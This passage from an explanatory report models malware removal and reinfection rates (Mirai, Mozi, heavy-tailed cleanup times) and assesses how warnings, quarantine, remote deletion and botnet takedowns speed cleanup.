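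| Phishing hosts found by search, first 4 weeks (Light Blue Touchpaper) | 20% | 0.056 | 18 weeks |
| Phishing hosts found by search, weeks 4–26 (Light Blue Touchpaper) | 37% | 0.021 | 47 weeks |

The percentages for weeks 4 to 26 refer to the hosts that attackers had not yet compromised again by week 4.

A mixture of models fits websites best, with a minority of cleaned sites behaving as in the SIS model and the rest roughly as in the SIRS model. After the first month, the reinfection rate for phishing hosts was 0.0054 per week, close to the δ of 0.005 in the worked example. However, a host in the SIRS model must lose its protection and then be found by an attacker before it is reinfected, so if all these hosts were protected at first, δ must have been higher than the reinfection rate. If some were vulnerable all along and attackers took months to find them, the reinfection rate is little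 help in estimating δ.

### Mirai after a restart

A restart clears Mirai but leaves the factory password unchanged, so the device becomes susceptible again as soon as it is back online, as in the SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model.

In The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017), Ken Munro of the security consultancy Pen Test Partners attributed the shrinking of Mirai botnets mainly to these restarts. SecurityScorecard had found 34,062 addresses with signs of Mirai between July and September 2017, compared with 184,258 over the twelve months to July. The second count is larger partly because it covers a longer period. Restarts alone also do not explain a decline, since people presumably restarted their cameras just as often in 2016, when Mirai was growing. For the botnets to shrink, removal must have sped up or reinfection must have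 slowed.

*Examining Mirai's battle over the internet of things*, by Griffioen and Doerr, suggests that reinfection by other bots was never enough to keep Mirai going. The researchers recorded 300 million attempts to infect 7,500 decoy devices, and report that Mirai and its variants would die out without continuous "bootstrapping", in which the operators keep starting new infections themselves. In the model, this corresponds to an R0 below 1, meaning that each infected device infected fewer than one other on average.

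A botnet with an R0 below 1 can still have a stable size. If the operators infect each vulnerable device at a rate ε, the SIS equation becomes

di/dt = (βi + ε)(1 − i) − γi

As long as few devices are infected, the infected share settles at about ε/(γ − β). If each device restarts once a day on average, γ is 7 per week, and a β of 5.6 per week gives an R0 of 0.8. If the operators infect 1% of the vulnerable devices per week, about 0.7% of all devices are infected at any time. Each infection that the operators start leads to four more on average before the chain ends. Without the operators, the botnet would disappear within weeks, but a modeller who saw only the stable 0.7% and applied the formula 1 − γ/β would conclude that R0 was 1.007 and that the botnet could survive on its own.

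### Mozi after its kill switch

Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers and video recorders, has survived without operators. In late 2023 somebody sent an update that removed Mozi from the infected devices and put an inactive program in its place. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen (*MoZombie*) monitored the botnet for ten months in 2025 and still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts per day. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and roughly 17,000 in 2022. Nobody appeared to be maintaining the malware, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022.

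Individual infections lasted a mean of 48.8 hours and a median of 10.4 hours. The mean gives a removal rate of 3.4 per week. The researchers measured lifetimes from attacks on a little over 2,000 monitored addresses, so they may have missed the beginning and end of some infections. Even if the true mean were several times longer, the botnet would have vanished within a few months without new infections. Since its size was stable, each infected device must have infected about one other, on average, before it was removed.

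The SIS model predicts this recovery after a single mass cleanup. In the worked example, cleaning 99% of the infected hosts in one day would cut infections from 50% to 0.5%. But β and γ would not have changed, so infections would return to 25% after about 18 weeks and continue rising toward 50%.

A steady supply of new vulnerable devices would also sustain the botnet, even if every cleaned device became immune. Mohammed and colleagues leave both explanations open. They could not follow a device from one infection to the next, because Mozi creates a new identifier each time. They saw one probable case of new devices being added in September 2025, when the number of attacking addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Most of the attacks from the affected networks used an old flaw in Netgear routers, so they suspect that someone had connected a batch of outdated devices.

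New devices are unlikely to account for most of the infections. The crawl of the Mozi botnet recorded about 350,000 member identifiers in roughly four months, or nearly 3,000 new ones per day. If each belonged to a different device, people would have to connect more than a million devices with these old flaws every year. Repeated infection of the same devices is a simpler explanation, which makes Mozi the best recent evidence for the SIS model.

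Mirai and Mozi attack similar devices and both return after cleanup, but only Mozi seems to have an R0 above 1. One possible reason is that every device infected with Mozi stores the malware and passes it on to the devices it infects, so the operators don't have to keep a central server running.

### Reinfections between two observations

An observer who checks a host once a week can't tell whether it stayed infected all week or was cleaned on Tuesday and reinfected on Thursday. Both cases look like one long infection, so the measured removal rate is too low.

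Suppose owners clean infected hosts at a rate γ and attackers reinfect the cleaned ones at a rate ρ. If the scans are a time T apart, the chance that a host found infected in one scan is clean in the next is

P = γ/(γ + ρ) × (1 − e^(−(γ + ρ)T))

An observer who doesn't know about the reinfections would calculate the removal rate as −ln(1 − P)/T. For devices that stay infected for a day on average and then stay clean for a day, the true removal rate is 7 per week, but the result depends on how often the observer scans:

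| Time between scans | Infected hosts found clean at the next scan | Apparent removal rate per week | Apparent mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | 6.9 | 1.0 day |
| 1 day | 43% | 4.0 | 1.8 days |
| 1 week | 50% | 0.69 | 10 days |
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0.17 | 40 days |

With weekly scans, the removal rate appears to be a tenth of its true value. If the modeller estimates β separately, the calculated R0 will be ten times too high.

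The error is much smaller when reinfection is slow. Google's Safe Browsing system normally waited 14 days before rescanning a hijacked site, unless the owner asked for a review. Even at the higher reinfection rate of the Search Quality sites, scans two weeks apart would understate the cleanup rate by only about 10%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that delayed checks may have made infections look longer than they were. The delay may also explain part of the gap between the two systems' reinfection rates, because Search Quality rechecked a site whenever Google's crawler visited it, so it was more likely to detect a brief recovery. Both systems counted two incidents separately only if they were at least a day apart, and Moore and Clayton counted only gaps of a week or more, so all of these reinfection rates are probably too low.

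Mozi's identifiers avoid this error because each new infection gets a new one. The resulting rate of 3.4 per week is a suitable γ for an SIS model, in which β accounts for the reinfections. In an SIR model, the same γ would make devices permanently immune at that rate, and the simulated botnet would soon run out of devices to infect.

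## When a few hosts stay infected for very long

In most removal data, such as the data on Mozi, Heartbleed and phishing sites, many hosts leave quickly and a few stay for a very long time, so the survival curve drops steeply and then flattens. A single removal rate can't describe such a curve, because a rate that fits the first week is much too high for the rest of the year. The few hosts that remain may cause most of the new infections.

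### How constant rates produce a falling hazard

Suppose half of all infected hosts have owners who clean them after 10 days on average, and the other half have owners who take 1,000 days. Within each half the hazard is constant, at 0.1 or 0.001 per day (0.70 or 0.007 per week). The survival curve for the whole population is the average of the two:

S(t) = 0.5e^(−0.1t) + 0.5e^(−0.001t)

The fast hosts leave first, so the slow ones make up a growing share of those still infected.

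| Days since infection | Still infected | Slow hosts among them | Removal rate per week | Mean lifetime at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.35 | 20 days |
| 10 | 68% | 73% | 0.19 | 36 days |
| 34 | 50% | 97% | 0.030 | 33 weeks |
| 60 | 47% | 99.7% | 0.0088 | 2.2 years |
| 100 | 45% | nearly 100% | 0.0070 | 2.7 years |

The removal rate falls 50-fold in 100 days, although no owner has become any slower.

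Owners could also become less likely to act over time, for example because they forget a warning. A single survival curve can't distinguish this from a mixture of fast and slow owners, but other information sometimes can. Rescorla found that out-of-date servers tended to be patched slowly, which suggests lasting differences between administrators.

### The median and the mean

The median lifetime in this example is 34 days. A modeller who assumes a constant hazard and treats this median as the half-life gets a mean lifetime of 34/0.693, or 49 days, and a removal rate of 0.14 per week. The true mean is (10 + 1,000)/2, or 505 days, which gives a removal rate of 0.014 per week.

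The reproduction number depends on the mean time a host stays infected. If each infected host infects 0.01 others per day, the mean of 505 days gives R0 = 0.01 × 505 = 5.05. A modeller who uses 49 days instead gets R0 = 0.01 × 49 = 0.49 and wrongly predicts that the malware will die out. A fast host infects 0.1 others on average and a slow host infects ten, so the slow half causes 99% of all infections.

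Averaging the removal rates is worse still. The average of 0.1 and 0.001 per day is 0.0505, which implies a mean lifetime of 20 days and an R0 of 0.2. The correct method is to average the lifetimes and then take the inverse. Ferraz de Arruda, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the distribution of recovery rates on disease spreading*, showed the effect in simulated networks of 100,000 hosts. As they made the individual recovery rates more unequal while holding the average constant, the transmission rate an infection needed to persist fell towards zero. A model that used only the average rate could therefore predict that an infection would die out when it would survive.

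Researchers may not notice the mistake even if they collect more data of the usual kind. Suppose they follow 1,000 hosts from this population for 90 days, and 457 are still infected at the end. If they count those 457 as cleaned on the last day, they get a mean of 48 days, which appears to confirm the 49 days estimated from the median. Dividing the total time spent infected by the number of removals, which is the better method when the hazard is constant, gives 88 days.

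An estimate that uses only the last month comes closer. Between day 60 and day 90, about 15 hosts leave in 13,900 host-days, which implies a mean of about 920 days for the hosts that remain. With so few removals, chance alone could shift that estimate by a quarter. A study of a few hundred hosts can therefore measure the median accurately and still leave the mean very uncertain.

### Removal rates that vary continuously

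Real owners don't fall into two neat groups. A common way to describe a continuous range of removal rates is the gamma distribution, in which the share of hosts with rate γ is proportional to

γ^(k−1)e^(−τγ)

The number k sets how unequal the rates are, and a smaller k means more hosts have rates near zero. The time τ sets the scale, and the average rate is k/τ.

A host with rate γ is still infected at time t with probability e^(−γt). Multiplying the distribution by this factor turns e^(−τγ) into e^(−(τ+t)γ), so the hosts that remain again have gamma-distributed rates, with τ + t in place of τ. Their average rate, which is the hazard of the whole population, is therefore k/(τ + t), and the survival curve is

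S(t) = (1 + t/τ)^(−k)

For large t, the infected share follows a power law, falling in proportion to 1/t^k. If k is 1, doubling the time halves the number of infected hosts, whether from one month to two or from five years to ten. The mean lifetime is τ/(k − 1) if k is above 1. If k is 1 or less, the mean is infinite because the area under the curve has no limit, even though the median may be only a few weeks.

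Saichev and Sornette (2009), in *Effects of Diversity and Procrastination in Priority Queuing Theory*, cite studies that found tails this heavy for outdated browsers, unpatched computers and computers still showing activity of Blaster, a worm from 2003. The share remaining in each state fell as a power law over several years, with an exponent of 1 or less. At an exponent of 0.5, the removal rate is 0.5/t, which is 0.0096 per week after one year and 0.0019 per week after five years. If the rate then stayed constant, the mean lifetime would be two years in the first case and ten years in the second.

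*Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (Maillart, Sornette and colleagues, 2010) examined the browser data more closely, using more than three years of Google's server logs and 44 browser versions. After a newer version was released, use of Firefox 3.0.3 fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.5. For Safari 2 the exponent was about 0.3, and the curve then appeared to level off at a group of users who would never update. Use of Firefox 1.5.0.8 fell almost exponentially, while use of 1.5.0.11, a later version in the same series, followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.9 before levelling off. An exponent measured for one update is therefore a poor guide even to later updates of the same program.

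Both papers explain the power laws with a queue of tasks. A user installs an update only after finishing everything else, and new tasks keep arriving. If tasks arrive about as fast as the user completes them, the backlog rises and falls like a random walk. The chance that it has not yet reached zero after time t declines as 1/√t, which gives an exponent of 0.5 even if all users are alike. If tasks arrive faster than the user finishes them, some updates never happen. Maillart and colleagues fitted the other curves by letting users differ in how overloaded they were.

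The good fit doesn't establish that queues are the cause, because cleanup rates that follow a gamma distribution across hosts can also produce a power law with any exponent. Not all malware has such a tail. If Conficker's cleanup hazard had been proportional to 1/t, it would have fallen by almost two thirds between the peak in late 2010 and September 2014. The measured rate of decline was nearly constant over that period, although new infections could have masked some of the change.

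### Early growth with a long tail

The mean lifetime gives R0 but not the speed of an outbreak, because infections that a host causes years from now contribute little to growth today. Let x(t) be the number of new infections per day at time t. The hosts infected a days earlier numbered x(t − a), a share S(a) of them are still infected, and each infects β others per day. Adding up all the earlier days gives

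x(t) = β ∫ x(t − a)S(a) da

If infections grow as e^(rt), that factor cancels and leaves

β ∫ e^(−rt)S(t) dt = 1

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is a form of the Euler–Lotka equation, which *Epidemics with general generation interval distributions* (2009) gives for epidemics in general. With a constant hazard it reduces to β/(r + γ) = 1, or r = β − γ, as in the SIR model.

For the two groups, the equation becomes

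0.01 × (0.5/(r + 0.1) + 0.5/(r + 0.001)) = 1

The solution is r = 0.0042 per day, or 0.030 per week, so infections double in about 163 days. If the hazard were constant and the mean lifetime were still 505 days, r would be 0.0080 per day and infections would double in 86 days. The modeller who relied on the median would have expected infections to halve every 67 days.

Growth is slower with the mixture because half of the new infections end almost at once, and the other half spread to new hosts over several years. At this growth rate, an infection that a host causes after 500 days adds only 12% as much to the outbreak as one it causes immediately.

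The same equation matters when a modeller estimates R0 from observed growth. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, point out that this inference is ambiguous because several equations relate growth to R0. In the example, a doubling time of 163 days gives an R0 of 1.2 if the modeller assumes a constant hazard with a mean of 49 days, and 3.1 with a mean of 505 days. The true value is 5.05. The lowest estimate implies that protecting 17% of hosts at random would stop the outbreak, but stopping it would actually require protecting 80%.

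For fast malware, the tail hardly affects early growth. If each infected host infects one other per day, the outbreak doubles in 0.73 days with the mixture and 0.69 days with a constant hazard that gives the same mean time infected. The tail matters later, when few vulnerable hosts are left and the malware survives on machines nobody has cleaned.

According to *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025), the equation may have no solution for a shrinking outbreak if the tail is too fat. With a power-law survival curve and an R0 below 1, infections therefore never settle into a constant percentage decline per week. They fall more and more slowly as the longest infections end.

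### Extinction and persistence

A long tail of infection times makes an outbreak more likely to persist than a constant hazard with the same median does, because the higher mean can raise R0 above 1. Other comparisons can give a different answer.

A single introduction is more likely to fail under the mixture than under a constant hazard with the same mean. When hosts infect others at a steady rate, the chance that one infected host starts a lasting outbreak is r/β, which for a constant hazard equals 1 − γ/β, as in the SIR model. This chance is 43% for the mixture and 80% for the constant hazard. It is lower for the mixture because half of the time the first infected host is a fast one, and its owner usually cleans it before it infects anything.

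Once established, however, the infection lasts longer with the mixture. Ball, Britton and Neal (2014) analysed an SIS model in which the lengths of infections can follow any distribution, in *On expected durations of birth-death processes*. In a large population, the average time from the established level to extinction is proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single introduction dies out. If the mean length is the same, the infection would therefore persist about 1.9 times as long with the mixture as with the constant hazard. It persists for the shortest time when every infection has the same length.

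Ball and colleagues also found that the established level depends only on the mean lifetime. According to Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, Cator and others had reached a similar result in 2013 for SIS models on networks. In the example, the usual formula for this level, 1 − 1/R0, gives 80% of hosts infected at any time.

But this result assumes that the length of each infection is drawn independently, so a host with a short infection may have a long one next time. If the same owners are always slow, the level of infection is much lower. When a share i of all hosts is infected, a clean host becomes infected at a rate βi, so a host with removal rate γ spends a share βi/(βi + γ) of its time infected. Averaging this share over both groups gives an i of 43%, with 81% of the slow hosts and 4% of the fast ones infected. The level is lower because most of the slow hosts are already infected and new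 infections of fast hosts soon end.

If the same hosts are slow to recover each time, a modeller can keep constant rates by splitting hosts into fast and slow groups, each with its own γ. If the length of each infection is drawn afresh, the model needs extra infected states instead, an approach that *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (2025) describes for recovery times that are not exponential. Tang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SIS Epidemic Modelling on Homogeneous Networked System*, derived equations that accept any distribution of recovery times directly. A fitted survival curve works in either kind of model, but choosing between them requires knowing whether the same hosts are slow each time.

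### Computer viruses that survived at low levels

Why malware persists was already a puzzle in the 1990s. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, tracked 814 viruses using reports in the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* from February 1996 to March 2000. Many disappeared within two months. After that, the share of viruses still in circulation fell exponentially. The mean lifetime was about 14 months for viruses that infected boot sectors or documents and six to nine months for those that infected program files, which correspond to rates of decline of 0.016 and 0.026 to 0.038 per week.

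These are lifetimes of virus strains, not of infections on single computers, so they can't be used as γ. A strain survives as long as any computer in use carries it, so it can last longer than any single infection.

The surviving viruses were also rare, each infecting about one computer in 1,000 or fewer, according to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*. In the standard SIS model, this would require every virus to have an R0 of about 1.001, which is hardly credible.

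Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani explained the low levels by the network, and gave every computer the same cure rate. In a scale-free network, most computers have few connections but a few hubs have a great many. Hubs catch a virus easily and pass it on widely, so in a large enough network it can persist at any transmission rate, although often at a very low level. In their model, computers had six connections on average, and the infected share was roughly

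2e^(−1/(3λ))

where λ is the transmission rate along one connection divided by the cure rate. One infected computer in 1,000 corresponds to a λ of 0.044. A computer with six connections would then infect only about 0.26 others before its owner cleaned it, yet the virus would survive.

*Impact of non-Poisson activity patterns on spreading processes* offers a different explanation, based on the irregular way people use email. Some users leave long gaps between sessions, which slows both the spread of a virus and its decline. The paper reports that this fits the observed decline time of about a year, whereas models with evenly spaced activity predict about a day.

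Slow cleanup by a few owners could have a similar effect. Suppose 99% of owners clean an infected computer after 10 days on average and 1% take 1,000 days, and each infected computer infects 0.06 others per day. The mean lifetime of an infection is then 19.9 days and R0 is 1.19. The usual formula predicts that 16% of computers will be infected, but if the same owners are always slow, only 0.8% will be. That is still above the observed one in 1,000, so unequal cleanup would explain only part of the puzzle unless R0 was closer to 1. The *Virus Bulletin* survival curves can't show how much each explanation contributed, because they track strains, not computers.

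### When slow hosts are also easier to infect

So far, the malware has been equally likely to reach fast and slow hosts. An owner who rarely cleans a computer probably also patches it late, which makes it easier to infect in the first place. Let v be how easily a host becomes infected, scaled so that the average is 1, and let L be how long it then stays infected. The mean lifetime of new infections is E[vL], so

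R0 = β(E[L] + cov(v, L))

where the covariance is positive if slow hosts tend to be easier to infect.

If slow hosts in the two-group example are three times as easy to infect as fast ones, they receive 75% of the early infections. The mean lifetime rises from 505 to 752 days, R0 rises to 7.5 and the doubling time falls from 163 to 104 days. If the slow hosts are a third as easy to infect, perhaps because they sit behind a firewall, R0 falls to 2.6 and infections take over 400 days to double.

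Early infections are then not typical of later ones. In simulations, *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach* found that infected machines were more susceptible than average, and that their average susceptibility fell as malware used up the easiest targets. If those targets are also the slowest to be cleaned, lifetimes measured early in an outbreak will overestimate the lifetimes of later infections.

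Tuschhoff and Kennedy (2025), in *Heterogeneity in and correlation between host transmissibility and susceptibility*, simulated outbreaks in populations of 1,000. They varied how strongly each host transmitted rather than how long it stayed infectious, but an increase in either raises the number of others a host infects. When the easiest hosts to infect also transmitted most, outbreaks were larger, faster and more likely than when the two traits varied as much but were uncorrelated. Even with an R0 of 0.8, up to 26% of introductions led to a major outbreak.

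An R0 below 1 would normally rule that out. Tuschhoff and Kennedy calculated this R0 for a first infected host chosen at random, but an infection that is already spreading tends to reach the hosts that are easiest to infect first. For the 2022 mpox outbreak in New York, their model had an R0 of 0.52 if the first host was chosen at random and 5.2 if the chance of being infected first was proportional to susceptibility. Someone who estimates γ from a random sample of hosts makes the same error, because the sample contains too few of the hosts that malware reaches.

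The correlation can also help defenders. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that a scale-free network regains an epidemic threshold if hosts recover at a rate proportional to their number of connections. Hubs then have no more time per connection to spread the infection than other hosts do. A company that cleans its central servers first would be using this effect.

### How device lifetimes limit the tail

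The formula can give an infinite mean lifetime, but the mean for real machines is finite because owners eventually stop using even the devices that nobody cleans. If owners retire devices at a constant rate μ regardless of infection, the survival curve becomes S(t)e^(−μt), and the mean lifetime can't exceed 1/μ.

The table below uses gamma-distributed cleanup rates. The median time to cleanup is 34 days in every case, without counting retirement. The last two columns add the retirement of hosts after five years on average, or a rate of 0.0038 per week.

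| Cleanup rates | Not cleaned after one year | Mean lifetime without retirement | Mean lifetime with retirement | Removal rate per week with retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all hosts | 0.06% | 49 days | 48 days | 0.15 |
| k = 2 | 3.4% | 82 days | 72 days | 0.097 |
| k = 1.5 | 5.1% | 116 days | 86 days | 0.082 |
| k = 1 | 8.5% | infinite | 119 days | 0.059 |
| k = 0.5 | 17% | infinite | 234 days | 0.030 |

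Retirement makes almost no difference to the mean length of infection when all hosts have the same cleanup rate, but it determines the mean when the distribution of infection lengths has a heavy tail. Doubling the average device life to ten years raises the mean from 234 to 339 days when k is 0.5, from 119 to 141 days when k is 1, and by less than a day when all hosts have the same rate. In the two-group example, retiring devices after an average of five years shortens the slow infections from a mean of 1,000 days to 646 and lowers R0 from 5.05 to 3.3.

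A very high R0 that comes from the tail is also a poor guide to how soon an outbreak becomes a problem. With a k of 1, no retirement and a β of 0.01 per day, R0 is infinite, but infections take 23 months to double. With retirement, R0 is 1.19 and the doubling time is more than four years. By then, many of the owners will have changed their habits or devices.

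## What makes removal faster

Retirement limits how long a device can stay infected, but devices often take years to be retired. Defenders who want faster removal can warn the owner, cut the machine off from the internet or delete the malware remotely. They can also seize the servers that control a botnet, which disarms it but usually leaves the malware on the machines. Researchers have tested warnings and disconnection in controlled trials. The evidence on remote deletion and seizures comes from individual operations, mostly reported by the authorities that carried them out.

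### Warning the people responsible

Three weeks after the disclosure of Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues emailed the abuse contacts (the addresses that network operators publish for complaints) responsible for about 150,000 vulnerable hosts. They emailed a random half of the roughly 4,600 contacts on 28 April 2014 and the rest on 7 May, so the second half served as a control group until then. After eight days, 39.5% of the notified contacts had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the others, a relative increase of 47%.

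These figures measure how quickly contacts began patching. A contact counted as soon as one host on its list tested safe, and the average list had about 33 hosts. The rate was 0.44 per week for notified contacts and 0.27 for the others. If operators had patched each host independently, host rates of only about 0.013 and 0.008 per week would have produced the same result. Operators often patch many machines at once, so the true host rates were probably higher.

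The email had most of its effect on the first day, when 20.6% of notified contacts began patching, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Over the following week, the rates were 0.27 per week for notified contacts and 0.20 for the control group. The control group caught up after its own email, and both groups reached about 57%. All 17 operators who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed and acted on it. They mostly said that their own scans had missed the remaining machines or that they did not control those machines. The list of addresses was therefore probably more useful to them than the warning.

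Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested notices about three less famous problems: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, firewalls that failed to filter IPv6 (the newer type of internet address), and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. Detailed emails sent directly to network operators worked best. After two weeks, notified contacts were three times as likely as the control group to have fixed at least one control system, and 2.4 times as likely to have fixed an IPv6 host. The notices had no significant effect on the amplifiers. Even in the most successful group, at most 18% of contacts had fixed anything, and repeat notices did not help.

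Many notices never reach anyone. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock and colleagues sent reports on 35,832 vulnerable websites but counted only 2,064 of the reports, or 5.8%, as successfully received. For half of the WordPress sites contacted through standard addresses, every email bounced. When the owner did read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%.

Multiplying 5.8% by 40% gives 2.3%, close to the effect the researchers measured, since 25.8% of notified sites with known WordPress flaws were safe after a month, compared with 23.3% of the control group. If every owner had read the report and 40% had fixed the flaw, the patching rate would have been about 0.11 per week instead of 0.063. This assumes that owners who never saw a report would have responded like those who did.

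Notices made far more difference to flaws that only the researchers knew about. Of the sites with such flaws, 12.6% were safe after a month if the researchers had sent a notice and 2.2% if they had not. The owners of these sites had no other reason to look for the flaw, whereas WordPress owners could get a fix through routine updates. This comparison is less precise than the WordPress one, because the control group had only four fixes and nine of the fixes among notified sites came from one supplier's repair of shared code.

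### Cutting off infected customers

An internet provider can make a warning hard to ignore by placing the customer in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that opens only a few approved websites and shows instructions for cleaning up. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this with a European provider. They randomly assigned 40 customers with Mirai infections to the walled garden, 40 to an email warning and 43 to a control group that received no warning for 14 days.

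After those 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 77% of those who received an email and 74% of the control group. The median infection lasted 26 hours for quarantined customers, 74 hours for those who received an email and 66 hours for the control group. Quarantine had a measurable effect and email did not, but the groups were so small that the difference between 92% and 74% amounts to about seven customers out of 40.

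| Measure and population | Rate per week without it | Rate per week with it | Mean lifetime without it | Mean lifetime with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, Heartbleed contacts, 8 days (Durumeric and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 3.7 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| Email, known WordPress flaws, 33 days (*Hey, You Have a Problem*) | 0.056 | 0.063 | 18 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Email, flaws unknown to others, 33 days (*Hey, You Have a Problem*) | 0.0047 | 0.029 | 4.1 years | 35 weeks |
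| Email, Mirai, 14 days (Çetin and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 10 days | 10 days |
| Quarantine, Mirai, 14 days (Çetin and colleagues) | 0.67 | 1.3 | 10 days | 6 days |

The first row counts contacts that had begun patching. The rates are calculated as if the hazard were constant over each period, although removal was fastest at the start.

The control group recovered quickly because restarting a device removes Mirai. About 37% of the group's infections disappeared from the data within an hour. Customers in the provider's business network, who also received no warnings, recovered more slowly, with 58% clean after 14 days, a removal rate of 0.43 per week. These customers may restart their devices less often.

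If customers had only restarted their devices, reinfection should have been rapid, because vulnerable devices in the laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. But only 5% of 97 customers from an earlier stage of the study were reinfected over five months, a rate of 0.0024 per week, which is far too low for an SIS model. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation. Many customers had run anti-virus software on their PCs, which would not have cleaned a camera, though some may also have changed a password or reset the router.

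In a model of spread, quarantine removes a host as soon as the provider cuts it off, even if the owner has not cleaned it. The cleanup rate determines how many hosts are still infected when they are released. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form, and the provider released anyone still in quarantine after 30 days. An earlier study by Çetin, Altena and colleagues covered 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers, so about 30% of the quarantines were repeats.

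Quarantine also depends on detection. On a typical day the provider's data feed listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses visible to the researchers' network telescope. If quarantine shortens the mean infection from 10.4 to 5.5 days for a tenth of hosts and does nothing for the rest, the overall mean falls only to 9.9 days.

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern among customers running vulnerable servers. According to its abstract, 87% of quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who received only an email and over half of those who received nothing. If the groups were followed for equal periods, the rate of fixing was about 1.4 times as high with quarantine as with email. Providers have little incentive to adopt quarantine widely because they pay for the support calls while most of the benefit goes to other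 networks.

### Deleting malware without the owner

In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's authorisation, deleted web shells from hundreds of US servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email system. A web shell is a script that lets an intruder control a server remotely. The FBI did not patch the servers or search them for other malware, so unpatched servers remained vulnerable, as in the SIS model.

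That year police also removed Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware. They seized its control servers in January and used them to send infected computers an uninstaller set to run on 25 April.

In 2025 the FBI announced that it had deleted PlugX, spyware used by a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, from more than 4,200 US computers over several months. According to Nextgov's *FBI deleted Chinese malware from 4,200 US computers* (2025), French police had gained access to the malware's command server and helped write the deletion commands with the security company Sekoia. Calculating a removal rate also requires the number of infected computers. Assuming the operation took five months, the rate would be 0.032 per week if it reached half of them, or 0.11 per week if it reached 90%.

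The FBI went further in April 2026 with Operation Masquerade. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of thousands of TP-Link routers to redirect their owners' traffic and steal passwords. According to the US Justice Department, the FBI sent commands that restored the settings and blocked the route the intruders had used to get in. Owners can undo the changes with a factory reset, which in the SIRS model would return a router to the vulnerable group.

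### Seizing a botnet's controllers

Seizing the devices that control a botnet is often quicker than cleaning the infected machines, but the two affect a model differently. In a 2022 operation against Cyclops Blink, a Russian military botnet, the FBI removed the malware from the controlling devices. The Justice Department pointed out that the owners of the thousands of other infected devices still had to fix them.

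Two operations in 2026 worked the same way. In March, the United States, Germany and Canada took down the infrastructure behind Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad (Tsvetkova, 2026, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*). At the end of August, investigators and the company CrowdStrike used a sinkhole to disrupt Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet dating from 2003. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, is working with internet providers to notify the victims. Cleanup therefore depends on the kind of notices that had limited effects in the trials.

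If a botnet spreads only when its operators tell it to, seizing the controllers stops new infections, and the number of infected machines then falls at the rate γ. At Conficker's net rate of decline, 0.009 per week, 63% of the machines would still be infected after a year. At 0.03 per week, about the rate for GameOver Zeus, 21% would be. If the malware spreads on its own, seizing the controllers may not reduce infections at all.

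Operators who regain control of a botnet can again use the machines that are still infected. Torpig's operators did so ten days after researchers had taken over the botnet's domains. Even after the machines are cleaned, operators can rebuild the botnet through new infections. Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it. This was about 42 weeks after the seizure of Emotet's servers and 29 weeks after the uninstaller ran.

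Police have responded by repeating their operations. In Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, they took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains used by several botnets that install other malware. Another round followed in May 2025.

### How much each operation must remove

Suppose the number of infected machines, N, grows at a rate r between operations, after allowing for ordinary cleanup. If the operations are a time T apart, N grows to Ne^(rT) before the next one. An operation that removes a share p leaves

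(1 − p)Ne^(rT)

For the botnet to shrink from one cycle to the next, this must be less than N, so

p > 1 − e^(−rT)

With a doubling time D, r is ln 2/D and the condition becomes p > 1 − 2^(−T/D). If infections double every 10 days and operations are 90 days apart, the botnet doubles nine times between operations. It grows 512-fold, so each operation must remove more than 511 of every 512 machines, or about 99.8%. If infections double every 90 days, removing just over half is enough.

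| Doubling time | Operation every 30 days | Operation every 90 days | Operation every 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 87.5% | 99.8% | practically 100% |
| 30 days | 50% | 87.5% | 99.98% |
| 90 days | 21% | 50% | 94% |
| 365 days | 6% | 16% | 50% |

Yearly rounds of removal can therefore contain only a slow-growing botnet, unless they remove nearly every machine or also slow its spread. In this formula, p is zero for an operation that only seizes controllers, although the operation may reduce r.

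Repeated operations that each remove a fraction p of the machines, at intervals of T, add an average of −ln(1 − p)/T to the removal rate. Removing half the machines every 90 days adds 0.054 per week, while removing 99.8% adds about 0.48. The timing of the operations still affects the damage. At the threshold, where removal balances growth, a botnet that doubles every 10 days grows to 512 times its smallest size in the 90 days between operations.

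The formula assumes that the botnet still has plenty of vulnerable machines to infect and that every infected machine is equally likely to be removed. If operations always miss the same hosts, and these make up a share u of the total, each infected host in that group would infect uR0 others in it. The infection can therefore persist there whenever uR0 is above 1, however often defenders clean the rest. With an R0 of 4, operations must be able to reach more than three quarters of all hosts to prevent this.

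### Objections to remote removal

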